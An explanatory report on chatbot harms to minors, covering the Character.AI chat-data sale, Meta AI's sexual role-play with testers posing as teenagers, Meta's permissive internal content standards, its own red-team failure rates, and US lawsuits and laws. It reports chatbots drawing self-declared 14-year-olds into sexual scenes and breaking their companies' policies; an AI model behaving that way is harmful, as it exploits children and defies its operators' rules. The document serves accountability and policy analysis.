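The sale also raised the question of who would get users' conversations. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the company's plan. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises a release by California's attorney general, who said the sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The records link each chat to a user's profile and include the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The attorney general also said that in some of the chats, characters drew children and adults into sexual conversations, an accusation no court has tested.

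The states argued that the company had promised never to sell users' data, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that before the auction, a bidder formed one day earlier had offered $10 million under terms that put no privacy limits on the buyer.

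In its 2 December announcement, the company denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says adults' information will move with the platform so they can keep their characters and chat histories, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to Smirks and Pangs. If the court makes this exclusion binding, that would meet the states' most serious objection for children the company has identified as minors. A child who registered as an adult, and whom the age checks missed, could still have their chats transferred.

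Excluding minors' records from the sale also does not settle whether the company will delete them. Deletion would protect children's privacy but could destroy evidence for pending cases, so a court may need to order that some records be preserved under restricted access.

The AI models are another problem, because the sale includes them and the company may have trained them on children's conversations. Garcia had asked the court to stop the company from training on her son's data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the bankruptcy court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them and whether it had the right to use the data. A delay might lower the price and leave less money for creditors, including families with claims. But removing whatever the models learned from those chats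 will be harder once the buyer has them.

Given how Replika users reacted to losing their characters, some adults who have spent years with a character may want the new owner to preserve it, while others may not want a newly formed company to have their sexual or deeply personal messages. The company lets users export their data or delete their accounts, which helps those who hear about the sale in time. Asking each adult before transferring their chats would respect both groups better than moving everything by default.

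## Meta AI: the 2025 reports, and the laws that followed

By spring 2025 nearly a billion people a month were using Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta also offered chatbot characters, some its own and some written by users with a tool called AI Studio. The reporter Jeff Horwitz published two investigations of Meta's chatbots that year. In the first, the chatbots took part in sexual role-play with test users who gave a child's age. The second showed that Meta's written rules had allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

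### The Wall Street Journal's tests

Concerns among Meta staff prompted the first investigation, which The Wall Street Journal published on 26 April 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexual Conversations with Underage Users*, testers set up accounts for users of different ages and held hundreds of conversations, telling the chatbot in some of them that they were underage. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* gives the claimed ages as 13 to 17. Other testers posed as adults.

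Engadget's *Meta’s AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations* recounts that both the official assistant and the user-made characters took part in sexual conversations and sometimes steered towards them. A month later, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) summarised the findings in a letter to Meta on behalf of 28 states. According to the letter, several of Meta's own personas and the vast majority of the user-made ones engaged in sexual role-play with adults. Some adult personas also did this with users who said they were children, and some personas written as children did it with adults.

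In one test, the assistant used the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. It asked whether she was ready and began a graphic scene when she said yes. In another, a user-made schoolgirl character played a sexual scene with a tester posing as a middle school principal. *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they're happy to make things sexual* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Meta had licensed the celebrity voices under contracts that restricted sexual use.

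When a tester asked what would happen if police walked in, the assistant described Cena's arrest and ruined career. The attorneys general also wrote that this showed the assistant knew its behaviour was wrong, but a language model can write a plausible arrest scene without judging its own conduct. The reply does show that the model could connect the user's stated age with a crime, so the conversation already contained the information needed to stop it.

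Meta staff had warned that the company was giving adults access to sexualised child personas and children access to chatbots that would play out sexual scenes. One employee wrote that Meta should not test such features on young people while their effects on mental health were largely unknown. The Journal reported that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits because the chatbots seemed boring, and that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Meta denied neglecting safeguards.

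### Meta's figure of 0.02%

Meta called the tests "manipulative" and said such use was so "manufactured" that it was hypothetical. It also said sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies that Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18 over 30 days. Dataconomy (2025) and EMARKETER both report this number, but it comes from Meta's spokesperson, so the two reports don't independently confirm it.

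Meta had a fair point about frequency, which the Journal's tests could not measure any more than the test of Character.AI on children's accounts could. The 0.02% figure does address frequency, but a small share of a very large number can still be large. It means one reply in 5,000. Suppose that 10 million minors used the chatbots in a month, about 1% of all users, and that each received 50 replies:

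10,000,000 × 50 × 0.0002 = 100,000 sexual replies a month

These user numbers are hypothetical. The number of children affected would also depend on how the replies were spread. If each reply went to a different child, 100,000 children would have received one. If each affected child had a single conversation containing 20 sexual replies, the number would be 5,000.

An average over all replies also hides differences between uses. Most teenagers may ask the assistant about homework. If romantic characters wrote only 1% of the replies but all of the sexual ones, 2% of those characters' replies would be sexual. And if Meta counted minors by the age on their accounts, the figure left out every child who had signed up as an adult.

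### "GenAI: Content Risk Standards"

On 14 August 2025 Horwitz, by then at Reuters, revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

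The standards allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to praise a child's attractiveness, and one example concerned an eight-year-old. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that a chatbot could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play. A chatbot also could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but this limit did not mention the 13- to 17-year-olds whom Meta officially admits to Facebook and Instagram.

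After Reuters sent questions, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said Meta's policies banned sexualising children and sexual role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta would not release the revised document.

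In a letter to Zuckerberg, the US senator Edward Markey (2025) called the error inexplicable, given who had approved the document. The drafters more likely chose these rules deliberately than included them by accident, because they wrote examples and drew one line between romance and sexual acts and another at age 13. The reviewers probably either missed the rules or accepted them. Their approval does not prove that they all read or endorsed the passages, since people sign off on long documents without studying each example. Markey also wrote that Meta changed the rules only after Reuters made them public, but Reuters reported that Meta removed the passages earlier, when its reporter asked about them.

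### A permissive rule and a broken rule

A company's rules may permit something harmful, or its model may do something the rules forbid. Better filters would not fix the first problem, because their designers would be following the same rules. A trained model can still break the rules after they are rewritten, so rewriting them is not enough to fix the second.

Meta seems to have had both problems. The standards permitted romance with children. The graphic scenes in the Journal's tests went beyond that, so if the ban on describing sexual actions to a child was already in force, the chatbots broke it. A rule that allows romance with a 14-year-old but bans sex is also hard for a model to follow, because romantic replies make later sexual ones more likely.

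A company that has tried to prevent a harmful reply can call it a malfunction, but that defence is much weaker when its own training standards allow such replies. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that producing troubling material is morally and technically different from letting a user post it, though the legal questions remain unsettled.

### What Meta changed for teenagers

After the Journal's report, Meta blocked sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors and restricted explicit content in the licensed voices. Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and would limit teenagers to characters meant for things like education and creativity.

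In October 2025 Meta announced that teenagers' Instagram accounts would by default show only what a PG-13 film might contain, and that the same standard would apply to AI chats. Fortune (2025) reported that children's advocates were sceptical. That week Meta also promised controls that would let parents turn off private chats with AI characters, though not the main assistant. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version with parental controls was ready. The suspension also covered users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction identified as teenagers.

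Suspending the characters removes the personas that make romance likely, and it doesn't require the model to recognise every romantic turn in a conversation. But teenagers kept access to the official assistant, and the Journal had obtained sexual role-play from that too. Protecting teenagers there still depends on training and filters.

### The New Mexico evidence

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, before either investigation, over the dangers Facebook and Instagram posed to children. The case later made internal documents about the chatbots public. Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

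Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. In one exchange, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard to let parents turn the AI off, but that the leaders of the AI group had resisted. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents. The filing included no messages written by Zuckerberg, so it is largely evidence of what employees understood him to have decided. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that romance with minors entered Meta's products unnoticed.

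Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified as an expert for the state, cited Meta's own tests. Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time in those tests, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Meta had not released the product it tested, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

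The 67% is compatible with Meta's 0.02%. Testers in such exercises try to provoke bad replies, so the 67% is a share of deliberate attempts, while the 0.02% is a share of all replies to minors, most of them probably about something else. One purpose of testing is also to keep products that fail from being released. But the result undercuts Meta's description of the Journal's method as contrived, because Meta used much the same method to check whether its own product was safe.

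### The New Mexico order and the August 2026 settlement

New Mexico won $942 million from Meta. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law at $5,000 each, or $375 million, and the judge added $567 million for young people's mental health after ruling that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. The judge also ordered five years of supervised reforms. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* lists time limits for minors, a ban on overnight notifications and protection against sexual extortion among the reforms, but nothing specific to chatbots. It also lists "rigorous age verification", but according to a note below the list, the court declined to require strict verification and left that choice to the legislature.

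A much larger case ended in August 2026, when Meta agreed to settle with a coalition of 51 attorneys general, by the California Attorney General's count. The settlement and a separate agreement with Texas could together cost Meta about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The states had sued over features of Instagram and Facebook that they said drove compulsive use.

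State officials treated chatbots as a separate problem. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said chatbots posed "a comparable concern". Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected the states to turn to them next. PPC Land found that the settlement preserves claims from certain state investigations identified in a Colorado letter. The settlement papers cite the letter but do not attach it, so the public cannot tell from them whether any of those investigations concern Meta's chatbots.

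### The federal inquiry and the new laws

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they run companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children, restrict children's use, approve characters and make money from engagement. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders did not require the companies to change their chatbots or check users' ages. The agency could use what it learns in later enforcement.

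Legislators had meanwhile begun to write rules specifically for companion chatbots. Megan Garcia, whose suit against Character.AI had drawn national attention, supported California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. Later that month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the stricter GUARD Act in Congress. New York already had a law on AI companions, but it dealt with suicide risk and disclosure.

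| | California SB 243 | GUARD Act, as introduced | New York's 2025 companion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users covered | All users, with extra duties for those the operator knows are minors | All chatbot users, with a ban on AI companions for minors | All users |
| Duty on sexual content | Reasonable measures against showing minors explicit images or telling them to engage in explicit conduct | No chatbots that knowingly or recklessly risk drawing minors into explicit conduct, including describing or simulating it | None |
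| Age check | None | Identity document or another reliable method; a typed birth date is not enough | None |
| Penalty | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | Fines of up to $100,000 | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Status | In force from 1 January 2026 | Introduced on 28 October 2025 | In force from 5 November 2025 |

SB 243 might not have covered much of what the Journal found. Its rule on sexual content applies to images and to direct statements that the minor should engage in explicit conduct. A chatbot that narrates a sexual scene involving the child's character in text may produce neither. The GUARD Act's wording fits written role-play much better because it includes describing and simulating explicit conduct.

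SB 243 also applies its protections for minors only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. An account with a child's birth date should meet that test. A child who registers as an adult and mentions being 14 mid-story is a harder case, and the law gives a company little reason to look for such remarks. California partly addressed this in a separate law, AB 1043, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operating systems and app stores to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account and to pass an age range to apps. A developer that receives the age range counts as knowing the user's age. The range will still be wrong if whoever sets up the device gives the wrong age.

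### Objections to the laws

The GUARD Act would require adults to prove their age before using any chatbot, including one that only helps with spreadsheets. This could create a record identifying people who use companions for sexual or deeply personal conversations, and the pending sale of Character.AI's platform would pass adults' chat histories to a new owner. A separate company could reduce the risk by confirming only that a user is over 18 and then deleting the document, but users would have to trust that it did. Limiting the check to services that allow romantic or sexual content would expose far fewer people.

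The free-speech objection is weaker against restrictions on sexual content than against restrictions on companion chatbots in general. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, even though the checks burden adults. A state could argue that explicit role-play deserves the same treatment. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, because minors have speech rights too and violence is not treated like sexual material. A law that keeps a 16-year-old from talking to a fictional detective looks more like the law in *Brown*, if courts accept chatbot replies as speech. The judge in Garcia's case left that question undecided.

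Teenagers would also lose conversations that have nothing to do with sex. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed another California bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably produce sexually explicit interactions, among other harms, and he thought it might ban minors from using them entirely. His worry was reasonable because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce such a reply. Supporters of the bill could answer that companies should not offer children a product they cannot make safe.

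A law could instead require companies to keep romantic personas away from minors, test their chatbots in long conversations, and publish the failure rates. Companies could then comply without guaranteeing that every reply is harmless, and teenagers could still use the detective character. Regulators would need access to the tests, since the public learned of Meta's 67% failure rate only because New Mexico sued the company.
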